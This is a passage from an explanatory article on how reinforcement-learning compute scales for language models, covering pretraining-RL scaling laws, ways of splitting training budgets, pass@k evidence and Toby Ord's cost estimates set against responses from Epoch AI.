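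Averaging over many problems smooths the curve only if the model learns to solve them at different times. Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using a mixture of six families of 1,000 problems each. The average over the mixture stayed near zero and then jumped to about 70% around step 200. All six families depend on code that handles collisions correctly, so the model probably learned to solve many of the problems at about the same time.

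Training on gradually harder problems can also fail. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on basic Manufactoria problems, then on one of two intermediate families that were about equally hard for existing models, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on the family that involved matching patterns of colours. It made little progress when the intermediate problems instead involved treating colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. Apparently, two problems need to share a method as well as be close in difficulty for training on one to help the model learn the other. On a harder family called PREPEND, the model never produced a complete solution, even when it was given partial credit.

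If HAS were one of 100 equally large families in a broad benchmark, its jump from 0 to 100% would raise the overall score by only one percentage point. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators separately track the problems a model can't solve at all.

Averaging over repeated runs can also hide sudden changes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied RL with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct, to versions of a model saved at different points in its earlier training. On synthetic school mathematics problems, early versions barely improved. A version from a later stage started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four runs reached 59% to 77.5%, so the other four gained only a few points on average, and no single run was close to the mean. The paper notes that researchers still disagree about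 whether to call such changes "emergence".

A model's behaviour can also change sharply while its score keeps rising. When Meta penalised Muse Spark for thinking time, the model's reasoning on the AIME and some other tests lengthened, shrank and then lengthened again. Meta calls this a "phase transition" and reports that the model improved during both periods of lengthening.

A fixed penalty could have this effect. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every 1,000 tokens incur a penalty of 0.01. Early in training, thinking for 10,000 tokens instead of 5,000 might raise accuracy from 60% to 75%, which adds 0.15 to the average reward and 0.05 to the penalty. Later, if the model can already score 90% with 5,000 tokens and only 92% with 10,000, the extra thinking adds just 0.02 to the reward for the same penalty, so RL favours shorter answers. Once the model has learned to reason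 more concisely, additional tokens may improve accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty again.

It is hard to judge from the term "phase transition" alone how abrupt the change was, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses it for any qualitative shift in a model, whether or not the shift is discontinuous. It also points out that a model's behaviour and its internal workings can change at different times. If Meta had plotted its scores against GPU-hours instead of training steps, they would rise more steeply during the compression and more gently once the reasoning lengthened again.

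## What sets the height and slope of the curve

The same RL training can help one model far more than another. Cheng and colleagues gave two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, 200 steps of RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.3% to 33.1%, but Gemma's only from 25.9% to 28.4%. Earlier training may explain part of the difference, since Qwen went straight from pretraining to RL, whereas Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions. The choice of problems also mattered, as Qwen reached 46.2% with 5,000 coding problems added to the mixture. A slope is therefore specific to the base model (the model as it stands when RL begins), the set of problems and the way the compute is spent.

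### Pretraining and RL in one law

Few researchers vary pretraining and RL together, because every extra pretraining run takes a lot of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* made this practical by using chess. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, written as sequences of moves. Next, they trained the models to imitate examples of reasoning, which consisted of possible continuations of a game. They then applied RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. They ran RL on four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting after different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

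One formula describes all 36 runs:

score = f(L) + g × (log10(C) − log10(Cref))

C is the RL compute and Cref is a fixed reference amount, which the researchers set at 10^20 operations. When C equals Cref, the second term is zero, so f(L) is the score at the reference amount of RL compute. It depends only on L, the model's loss on unseen games at the end of pretraining. With the fitted constants, rounded slightly,

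f(L) = 0.03 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × L)

which gives these scores on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

| Pretraining loss | Predicted score after 10^20 operations of RL |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9% |
| 0.55 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 24% |
| 0.45 | 43% |

Each equal reduction in loss raises the score by more than the last, but loss can only fall so far because human moves are never fully predictable. The researchers' pretraining fit puts the lowest possible loss at 0.412, where the formula predicts a score of about 68%. Pretraining loss predicts the score better after a lot of RL than after a little. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from 0.93 at 10^16 operations to 0.99 at 10^20.

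The other quantity, g, is the slope. It grows with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Ten times as many tokens made the RL line steeper by 1.6 to 1.9 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, depending on which models the researchers included in the fit. Ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. The correlation between the slope and the logarithm of the tokens is 0.84, so the slope is harder to predict than the height. (The paper calls this figure a Pearson correlation in one place and a Spearman correlation in another.)

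Suppose, as an invented example, that one model scores 24% at the reference compute, with a slope of 5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. A second model, pretrained on ten times as many tokens, scores 34% with a slope of 6.7 points. At a hundredth of the reference compute, the models would score 14% and about 21%, so the second model's lead grows from about 7 points to 10 as RL compute rises to the reference level. The first model would need 100 times the reference compute to reach 34%.

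More pretraining makes RL faster, probably in part because RL learns only from problems that the model solves some of the time. The chess runs used eight attempts per puzzle. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, about 8% of these groups of eight contain at least one success, compared with about 34% if it succeeds on 5%.

Test difficulty may also affect the slope. A weak model can have a low slope because it is still at the flat bottom of its sigmoid, and the stronger chess models had low slopes on easy puzzles because they were near the top. The claim that stronger models have steeper curves therefore applies to puzzles that are not too hard for the weaker models or too easy for the stronger ones.

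The ceiling also depends on pretraining. In ten runs of 20-million-parameter models that used the same RL recipe and differed only in pretraining, the fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%. Models with lower pretraining loss generally had higher ceilings. This 35-point range is larger than the nine-point difference that Khatri and colleagues showed recipe changes can make.

The formula is less reliable for models larger than those used to fit it. When the researchers predicted the runs of each model size from a fit to the other sizes, the typical error was below 2 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest. They treat 4.8 points as the best available estimate of the error for models above 680 million parameters.

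The researchers also used the formula to estimate how to split a total budget without training every combination. They considered 13 model sizes and, for each budget, about 400 ways of dividing the compute. The best share for RL was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice, and rose to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was best. At small budgets, starting RL earlier did not make up for the weaker base model. These percentages are imprecise because the predicted score barely changes near the best split, but the whole range of nearly optimal splits moves towards RL as the budget grows.

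The percentages may not apply to language models. Loss fell much faster with additional pretraining data in the chess models than it does in language models, which changes how much each extra unit of pretraining helps. The chess models also use a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and need no knowledge of the world.

The general pattern seems to carry over. The same researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and saved 14 checkpoints, the first after 10 billion tokens. They then trained each checkpoint with the same RL on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Because they used only one pretraining run of one model, the results cannot separate the effect of data from that of model size.

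Cursor found the same relationship between loss and height in a coding model with 30 billion parameters. It continued the model's pretraining on code with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version an identical RL run. Versions with lower loss on code reached higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps. Three versions are too few to fit a formula, but the model is more than 40 times the size of the largest one in the chess fit.

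### Larger models learn faster, up to a point

The chess study varied the amount of pretraining data more than it varied size, and its largest model was small by current standards. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, concentrated on size. They applied RL to seven models of the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems in order of increasing difficulty. They measured the failure rate F on 500 held-out problems, which they call the test loss. It follows a power law:

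log(F) = −k × log(C) + E

E sets the height of the line and k its steepness. If k is 0.1, every tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the failure rate by 0.79. A model that fails 60% of the time would fail 48% of the time after one tenfold increase and 38% after two. Its score rises by 12 points and then by 10, so the gains shrink slowly, whereas under the log-linear law they would stay constant.

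A power law of this kind cannot level off below 100%. Khatri and colleagues fitted such a curve to the early part of a run, and it predicted a perfect score for a model that levelled off at about 65%. The close fit that Tan and colleagues report (an R² above 0.99) therefore supports the formula within the range they measured but is weak evidence about where their models would stop improving.

The steepness k depends on the number of parameters N:

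k = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Kmax is the steepness that an extremely large model would approach, and N0 is the size at which a model reaches half of it. If N0 were 8 billion parameters, a model with 0.5 billion would have 6% of the maximum steepness, one with 32 billion 80%, and one with 72 billion 90%. Larger models always learn more from each tenfold increase in compute, but the benefit of additional size shrinks toward zero.

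Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to the models with up to 32 billion parameters. The steepness it predicted for the 72-billion-parameter model was close to the measured value. Their evidence for levelling off is weaker than their evidence that size helps, because it rests largely on the step from 32 to 72 billion parameters, and there is no larger Qwen2.5 model to check the trend. They also tested no mixture-of-experts models, although many recent large models use that design.

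A smaller model can score higher than a larger one at the same compute budget, because each RL step uses less compute and the model can train for more steps. The 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 72-billion-parameter one at the lower budgets, but the larger model overtook it as the budget grew.

Model size alone does not determine the height. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted, but the largest Llama reached only about 50% on the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen. The two models are almost the same size and went through the same RL, so the gap must come from differences in their design and pretraining.

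The slope measured on one subject is a poor predictor of the slope on another. In the Qwen experiments, RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests, from school problems to the AIME. It barely improved scores in programming or science, and the larger models became worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that even the direction of the effect can depend on the base model. After RL on the same mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B's score on the planning test ACPBench rose by 12 points, while Gemma's fell by 4.

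(Scaling studies of RL outside language models can't settle these questions. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, for instance, covers agents that learn two video games without any pretraining on text.)

The chess, Qwen and Cursor results indicate that a better base model raises the line of performance against RL compute, and the chess and Qwen results indicate that it usually makes the line steeper too. A developer that improves its base model between two RL runs can therefore gain more than the earlier curve predicted, even with the same RL recipe. For the same reason, readers of a chart that combines several generations of models may attribute gains from pretraining to RL compute.

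### Dividing the RL budget

Two runs with the same base model and the same total compute can still follow different curves. If compute is counted in attempts, the total is

C = B × n × M

where B is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of attempts at each problem and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per update and a budget of about a million attempts, a developer can make 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 64 updates with 512 attempts per problem.

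Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare such choices on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the best number of attempts per problem grows with the compute budget and then levels off. With more attempts per problem, the score climbs more slowly at first but keeps rising for longer.

The best number of attempts per problem depends on how difficult the problems are. On problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number rose to 512, and 2,048 attempts did no better. On problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number was lower, and 512 attempts gave a worse final score. Making many attempts per problem uses much of the budget on problems the model never solves, while making fewer allows more updates on problems it has begun to solve.

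The effect of extra attempts also depended on difficulty. They mainly made the model more reliable on easier problems, raising the share for which all four sampled answers were correct, while on harder problems they mainly raised the share with at least one correct answer out of four. One likely reason extra attempts help is that improving on one problem can make a model worse at another. In these experiments, larger groups of attempts spread progress more evenly across problems, so fewer remained unsolved at the end of the run.

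A published curve may appear to approach a ceiling because the run kept 8 attempts per problem throughout, even though the same base model would have kept improving with 64. Khatri and colleagues saw little difference between 8 and 32 attempts, but Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested a much wider range, from 8 to 2,048.

The supply of problems sets another limit, although developers can reuse problems up to a point. Tan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on smaller and smaller sets of problems while holding the total number of training examples constant. Using each problem 25 times worked as well as using fresh ones, but using each 100 times led to overfitting, in which a model improves on its training problems at the expense of new ones. In the *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments, cutting the training set from 6,000 problems to 500 lowered the best number of attempts from 512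 to 256, again because of overfitting.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, tested how to divide a fixed budget of computing operations among generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the attempts. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and looked for the split that gave the highest training reward. When simple rules provided the reward, the best runs used about 72% of the budget for updates. When a second language model scored the individual steps of each solution, the best share for updates fell to about 44%, because the scoring model used part of the budget.

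The 72% figure is a share of operations, while the finding that most RL compute goes to generating answers is based on GPU-hours. By the chess study's estimate, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so a run that learns once from every token would use three-quarters of its operations on updates. Generation still takes more GPU-hours, because a GPU that generates text one token at a time leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle.

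The best split also depends on the goal. With the step-scoring model, a 44% share for updates gave the highest training reward, but a run with a larger share gave the most correct final answers. Across five kinds of reward, the best accuracy on 500 questions ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%, a gap of only eight questions. Wilhelm and Kao used only two attempts per problem and few repeated runs, and they do not propose a general rule. They recommend that researchers publish the split along with the total, since two runs with the same number of operations may have done quite different work.

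### Whether RL goes beyond the base model

If RL only strengthens what a base model can already do, pretraining sets a hard limit on what any amount of RL can achieve. The main evidence for this view comes from pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reported that RL-trained models do better with a few attempts, but that their base models match or overtake them when k, the number of attempts, is large. By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that unusually long RL training widened the range of problems its model could solve.

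Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in a single model, Qwen3-14B. They drew 1,024 answers to each question before and after RL on mathematics.

| Attempts | AIME 2024, before RL | AIME 2024, after RL | BoxNet, before RL | BoxNet, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| 16 | 51.4% | 67.2% | 17.9% | 28.7% |
| 256 | 75.9% | 78.9% | 30.1% | 40.5% |
| 1,024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

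On the AIME, the base model overtook the RL-trained one somewhere between 256 and 1,024 attempts. On the planning puzzle BoxNet, the base model never caught up, and it was furthest behind at 1,024 attempts, where the version trained on both mathematics and code reached 67%. Like *ProRL*, Cheng and colleagues found the largest gains in coverage mostly where the base model had solved few problems.

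The decline on the AIME is weaker evidence than it looks. The fall from 90% to 83.3% is a loss of two questions out of 30, and the same model gained two on the 2025 AIME. Luck also matters a lot with so many attempts, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. The base model may also have reached some of its correct answers through faulty reasoning. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which checking the reasoning as well as the answer changed such comparisons.

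Even a real change in coverage may not involve new abilities. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. It has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL makes the successful strategy ten times more common, that chance rises to 64%. The reverse change would lower it from 64% to about 10%. Cheng and colleagues proved that coverage can rise or fall solely because a model changes how often it uses strategies it already has. A higher pass@1024 on BoxNet therefore doesn't prove that RL taught the model to do anything new.

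In chess, researchers can see how RL changes a model's preferences by calculating the probability that the model gives to every legal move. The chess study found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, so RL was doing more than uniformly sharpening existing preferences. But it also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps explain why the gains in pass@1 did not carry over to pass@16.

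The researchers describe the rare correct moves as "nearly absent" before RL, but a move with a probability of 4% has a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts. For a single move, the result is therefore compatible with RL only bringing out what the base model could already find. But if solving a whole puzzle takes three such moves and their chances are independent, the base model would play all three only about once in 16,000 attempts. RL can make the model find such a solution regularly.

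Stronger evidence that RL can go further comes from problems that the base model never solved in testing. Sun and colleagues' model failed 128 times at each problem in one DELTA family, then mastered the family after training, though it needed partial credit to get started. Cheng, Xie and colleagues also trained a model on problems that it had failed 128 times in a row. With larger groups of attempts, it solved more of these problems at least once, but it became less reliable and its average score fell. In both experiments, 128 failures cannot rule out an initial success rate of, say, one in 10,000.

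No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a base model is unable to solve a problem, so a strict boundary around what it can solve is impossible to test. The number of attempts a solution takes can be measured, and for most purposes that number is what matters. On the AIME, the RL-trained Qwen model was still ahead of its base model at 256 attempts per question, more than most users would pay for or be able to check. Developers who want a model to solve a wider range of problems within a moderate number of attempts may still do better to use their compute for pretraining. In all but the smallest of the chess models, pass@16 stayed almost flat or fell slightly during RL, and more pretraining often raised it further than the same compute used for RL.

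## What each further tenfold increase costs

A developer can put more compute into pretraining, RL or longer thinking, and the best choice depends on how much each improves performance. In October 2025, Ord tried to estimate how much compute each of the three needs to produce the same improvement. He concluded that RL had produced large gains from little compute only because laboratories started with almost no RL compute, and that this period was nearly over.

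### Half the slope, twice the orders of magnitude

Ord uses the two AIME plots for o1, where each tenfold increase in thinking compute adds about 30 points and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16.5. Raising the score from 20% to 80% therefore takes 100 times as much thinking compute. With RL compute, it takes 60/16.5 = 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times as much. Ord rounds this up to four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times.

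The uncertainty in the slope matters more than the rounding. Given small errors in reading the chart, the slope could be anywhere from 13.5 to 19.5 points, so the factor could be anywhere from 28,000 down to 1,200. The later chart that includes o3 has a slope of 15.5 points, which gives a factor of about 7,400.

If RL compute has half the slope of thinking, matching the gain from multiplying thinking by some factor requires multiplying RL compute by the square of that factor. Tripling the thinking helps about as much as using 10 times the RL compute, and using 100 times the thinking helps as much as using 10,000 times the RL compute.

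Ord checked this rule against OpenAI's charts of score against tokens. o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens, and OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much training compute, so the rule holds for that pair. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on a software test and on GPQA Diamond. This comparison is weaker evidence because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute. He noted that another tenfold increase would fit the rule, but an increase inferred from the rule can't be used to confirm it.

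Both comparisons attribute the entire gain to RL compute, although other things also changed between the models. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science* for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If they are right, better pretraining did not cause the gains, but better training problems and a better recipe could have contributed. In that case, the extra compute alone helped less than tripling the thinking time would have.

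How RL compute compares with longer thinking also depends on the test, and AIME scores rise unusually steeply with more thinking. On SWE-Bench Pro, AISI found a gain of only about one point per tenfold increase in tokens at large budgets. Cognition's preview of SWE-1.6 gained very roughly 5.5 points on the same test for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The models and budgets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but on long software tasks more RL compute may raise scores more than further thinking does.

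### The price of a GPT-sized step

Ord also compares RL with pretraining. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as their predecessor. He takes a hundredfold increase in training to be worth about a thousandfold increase in thinking. Squaring the thousandfold figure gives a millionfold increase in RL compute for a gain the size of one GPT generation.

| Link | Ord's value | What it rests on |
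|---|---|---|
| RL against thinking, o1 | Half the slope | Measured, from a chart without compute figures |
| RL against thinking, o1 to o3 | 10 times the RL for 3 times the thinking | RL multiple disclosed, token ratio read from a chart |
| RL against thinking, o3 to GPT-5 | The same | Token ratio read from charts, RL multiple guessed |
| Pretraining against thinking | 100 times for 1,000 times | Borrowed from a board game and a rough general estimate |
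| RL against pretraining | 1,000,000 times for 100 times | Calculated from the other links |

Ord calls the result an educated guess. Its weakest link is the one to pretraining, which comes partly from Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself, on the board game Hex. He varied test-time compute by changing how many positions the program searched before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in test-time compute. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would replace a 225-fold one, well short of 1,000.

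AlphaZero has no pretraining, so Jones's Hex experiment compared RL compute with thinking compute, and RL compute was worth slightly more. A shallow RL slope is therefore not a general property of reinforcement learning. It is unclear how much this result applies to language models, because Jones's program could learn perfect play on that board in under three hours on one GPU.

Ord's other source is an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. More recently, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped language models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best models in each group needed for the same score on GPQA Diamond. With about a tenth of the training compute, models needed 1.6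 million tokens instead of 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is very close to Jones's figure.

Small changes in this link have large effects, because the calculation raises it to the fourth power.

| Source of the exchange rate | Thinking worth 10 times the training | Thinking worth 100 times the training | RL compute for a GPT-sized step |
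|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | 14 times | About 200 times | About 40,000 times |
| Jones | 15 times | 225 times | About 50,000 times |
| Ord | 32 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end | 100 times | 10,000 times | 100,000,000 times |

The two measured rates imply a compute increase about a twentieth the size of Ord's, which would still be very large. To illustrate a millionfold increase, Ord says xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 GPUs in its cluster with five new data centres the size of the whole cluster, and use five years of the world's electricity. If RL compute already equals pretraining compute, even the lowest figure in the table would multiply total training compute by 5,000. That would take about six years at the rate Epoch AI gives for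 growth in training compute, about fourfold a year.

### One bit for a long attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord proposed a reason why RL compute might improve models so little, based on how much information a model receives for each token it processes.

In pretraining, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, which is the information needed to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. By late in pretraining, the model can already guess most of the text, so the average token gives it only about 3 bits of new information.

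In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model receives at most one bit of information per attempt, and it reaches that maximum only when it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds on 10% of attempts, the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08, because the result is more predictable. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, the maximum is 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, it is three million times less.

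Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two open models for agentic work whose attempts during training averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. At that length, a pass-or-fail reward would have given the models at least 300,000 times less information per token than late pretraining does.

These numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord gives several reasons not to rely on them too heavily. A model may not absorb everything it sees in pretraining. Learning whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Developers can also give more detailed rewards. Xiaomi did so by having an AI grader compare the attempts at each task, so that two solutions that both passed the tests could earn different rewards. The grader used 12.7% of the larger model's RL budget.

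The argument also does not explain RL's low slope, since a constant inefficiency shifts the curve to the right without flattening it. When a reader raised this in the online discussion of his essay, Ord agreed that his explanation did not quite fit.

Ord suspects that the scarcity of information in RL training limits the breadth of what models learn. Pretraining teaches a model thousands of things that developers didn't target, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, whereas RL may mostly improve the tasks they choose to train on. The experiments by Tan and colleagues fit this idea, since RL on mathematics barely improved their models' programming. If this holds more widely, a tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model's general abilities less than its gains on trained-for benchmarks suggest.

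### Cheap until RL catches up with pretraining

Despite the poor exchange rate, Ord thinks RL was an excellent deal at first, because a tenfold increase in a tiny budget is still tiny. If RL uses r times as much compute as pretraining, raising it tenfold multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | Total before (pretraining = 1) | Total after | Total multiplied by |
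|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 10% to 100% | 1.10 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 100% to 1,000% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Under the log-linear law, the tenfold increase in RL compute in each row adds the same number of points, while the first requires 9% more compute and the third requires 450% more. Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, but the 1% and 10% figures are assumptions because OpenAI has not said what share of its compute went to RL.

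Developers can spend more on RL than on pretraining, but whether they should depends on how much people use the model. Suppose that pretraining cost $100 million and that, as in Ord's rule, ten times the RL compute improves performance as much as three times the thinking. Raising RL spending from 1% to 10% of the pretraining cost adds $9 million. Tripling the thinking instead would add twice the current cost of running the model, so RL is cheaper if that cost exceeds $4.5 million over the model's lifetime. Raising RL spending from 100% to 1,000% adds $900 million, so RL is cheaper only if the lifetime running cost exceeds $450 million. The extra $900 million could still be worth paying for a very widely used model.

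The final training run is also only part of the expense. Epoch AI warns that the experiments needed to choose problems, rewards and techniques could cost far more than the run itself. In the ScaleRL study, for example, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, about four times as many as their longest run took.

Training tasks add to the cost. According to Kourabi and Patel, a working copy of a website, in which an agent can practise ordering food or filling in forms, often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. That comes to several million dollars, though a developer can reuse the copies for its next model.

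### What developers have disclosed

Few companies say how much of their training compute goes to RL, and the figures that exist do not all measure the same thing.

| Model | Spending relative to pretraining | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | RL |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 5% | Post-training, outside estimate |
| Qwen models, early 2026 | About 5% | Post-training, outside estimate |
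| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Post-training |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Roughly 10% | RL, calculated below |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Roughly 17% | RL, calculated below |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | RL, from a company chart |

Post-training means everything after pretraining, including RL and training on worked examples. Kourabi and Patel estimated the figures for Qwen and Gemini but do not explain how. They say that Google increased the share for Gemini 3, but that the share was probably still small compared with those of other laboratories.

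Outside estimates like these can be far off. Epoch AI put the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 at about 20% of pretraining, but DeepSeek's own figures in *DeepSeek-R1* are much lower. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same 512 GPUs as R1-Zero, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare worked examples. Even with R1-Zero's 198 hours included, the total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of pretraining by the same measure used to get 3.75% for R1-Zero alone.

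DeepSeek had raised its spending by December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes open models' weakness on hard tasks to insufficient post-training compute, and reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek used this budget to train separate specialist models in six areas, such as mathematics and agentic coding, whose answers became training data for the final model, and then to run RL on all the areas together. It isn't clear how much of the budget went to RL.

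The Grok 4 figure comes from a chart in xAI's launch video. Ord reads the chart as showing about as much RL compute as pretraining compute, which makes Grok 4 the outlier in the table, even compared with models released more than a year later.

Xiaomi reports spending $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash. It does not report the cost of pretraining, but we can estimate it from figures in *MiMo-V2.6*. Pretraining takes about six operations per token for each active parameter (one that the model uses for a given token). Pro has 42 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 7.6 × 10^24 operations. Flash has 15 billion and was pretrained on 48 trillion tokens, which takes 4.3 × 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations and cost $6 million. At that price, pretraining cost about $15 million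 for Pro and $9 million for Flash, so RL added roughly 17% and 10% to those costs. Either share could be wrong by a factor of two, because Xiaomi may have paid different prices and the calculation leaves out an intermediate training stage.

For that money, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. Another tenfold increase in RL compute for Pro would cost Xiaomi about $23 million more, making the model's total training cost about 2.3 times as high. Another 14-point gain would take Pro to 87, leaving little room for further gains of that size.

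### How large the RL share should be

The best amount of RL compute may be less than the amount of pretraining compute. Suppose the score is the sum of two logarithmic terms, one for pretraining compute and one for RL compute. Adding a little compute to either then raises the score in proportion to that term's slope divided by the compute already used for it. The best split makes these two gains equal, which happens when the compute for each is proportional to its slope.

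By Ord's exchange rates, a GPT-sized step takes two tenfold increases in pretraining compute, three in inference compute or six in RL compute, so the gains per tenfold increase are in the ratio 3:2:1. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he therefore suggested that developers might divide their compute in roughly the same ratio. RL would then use a third as much compute as pretraining, or a quarter of all training compute.

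That is close to the 20% to 28% that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found in chess experiments, using a different method. The agreement could easily be luck, because Ord's rates are rough and chess models have little in common with language models. But if the ratio is about right, it stops making sense to increase RL compute alone well before it equals pretraining compute. Xiaomi's larger model could double its RL compute before it should start increasing pretraining as well, and xAI would already have passed that point.

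The best split between training stages may also change as budgets grow. In the chess study, it shifted towards RL. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies the same question in a simplified mathematical model of pretraining, training on worked examples, and RL. Pretraining again receives the largest share, but the best share for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls. These results may not carry over to large language models, and Ord expects pretraining's share to decline as developers run out of good text.

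### Steeper lines from better recipes and data

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that the evidence on RL slopes is thin and probably out of date. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL made up so little of the training cost that the company had little reason to make it efficient. Later recipes may do much better. Epoch AI cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used.

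Doubling the slope would halve the number of orders of magnitude in Ord's estimate. At 33 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take about 66 times as much RL compute, rather than 4,300 times as much. Adding RL compute would then improve AIME scores as efficiently as adding compute for thinking.

As Epoch AI acknowledges, the ScaleRL comparison used far less compute than o1 and o3. Steep gains also don't necessarily continue as compute grows. ScaleRL's curve levelled off at about 61% with the standard length limit, and of the two runs by Cheng and colleagues, the steeper one flattened first. A better recipe certainly reduces the compute needed for the next few points, but it is less clear that it keeps doing so through every later tenfold increase.

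The reader who had objected to the information argument made a similar point about data. When RL was cheap, laboratories found it easier to add compute than good training problems, so models trained on the same problems repeatedly and learned less each time. As compute becomes the larger expense, developers will spend relatively more on new problems, and the slope should partly recover. The reader guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, compared with three times as many in Ord's chain. A GPT-sized step would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, rather than a million times as much.

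Developers have been adding data. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments (simulated settings in which an agent can act) and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. But usable problems are scarce even where raw material is plentiful. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and produced 21,336 tasks that a program could check, fewer than one in twenty. No published experiment in this debate measures how the RL slope changes when data and compute grow together, so the reader's estimate is as much a guess as Ord's.

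### Who pays for the longer thinking

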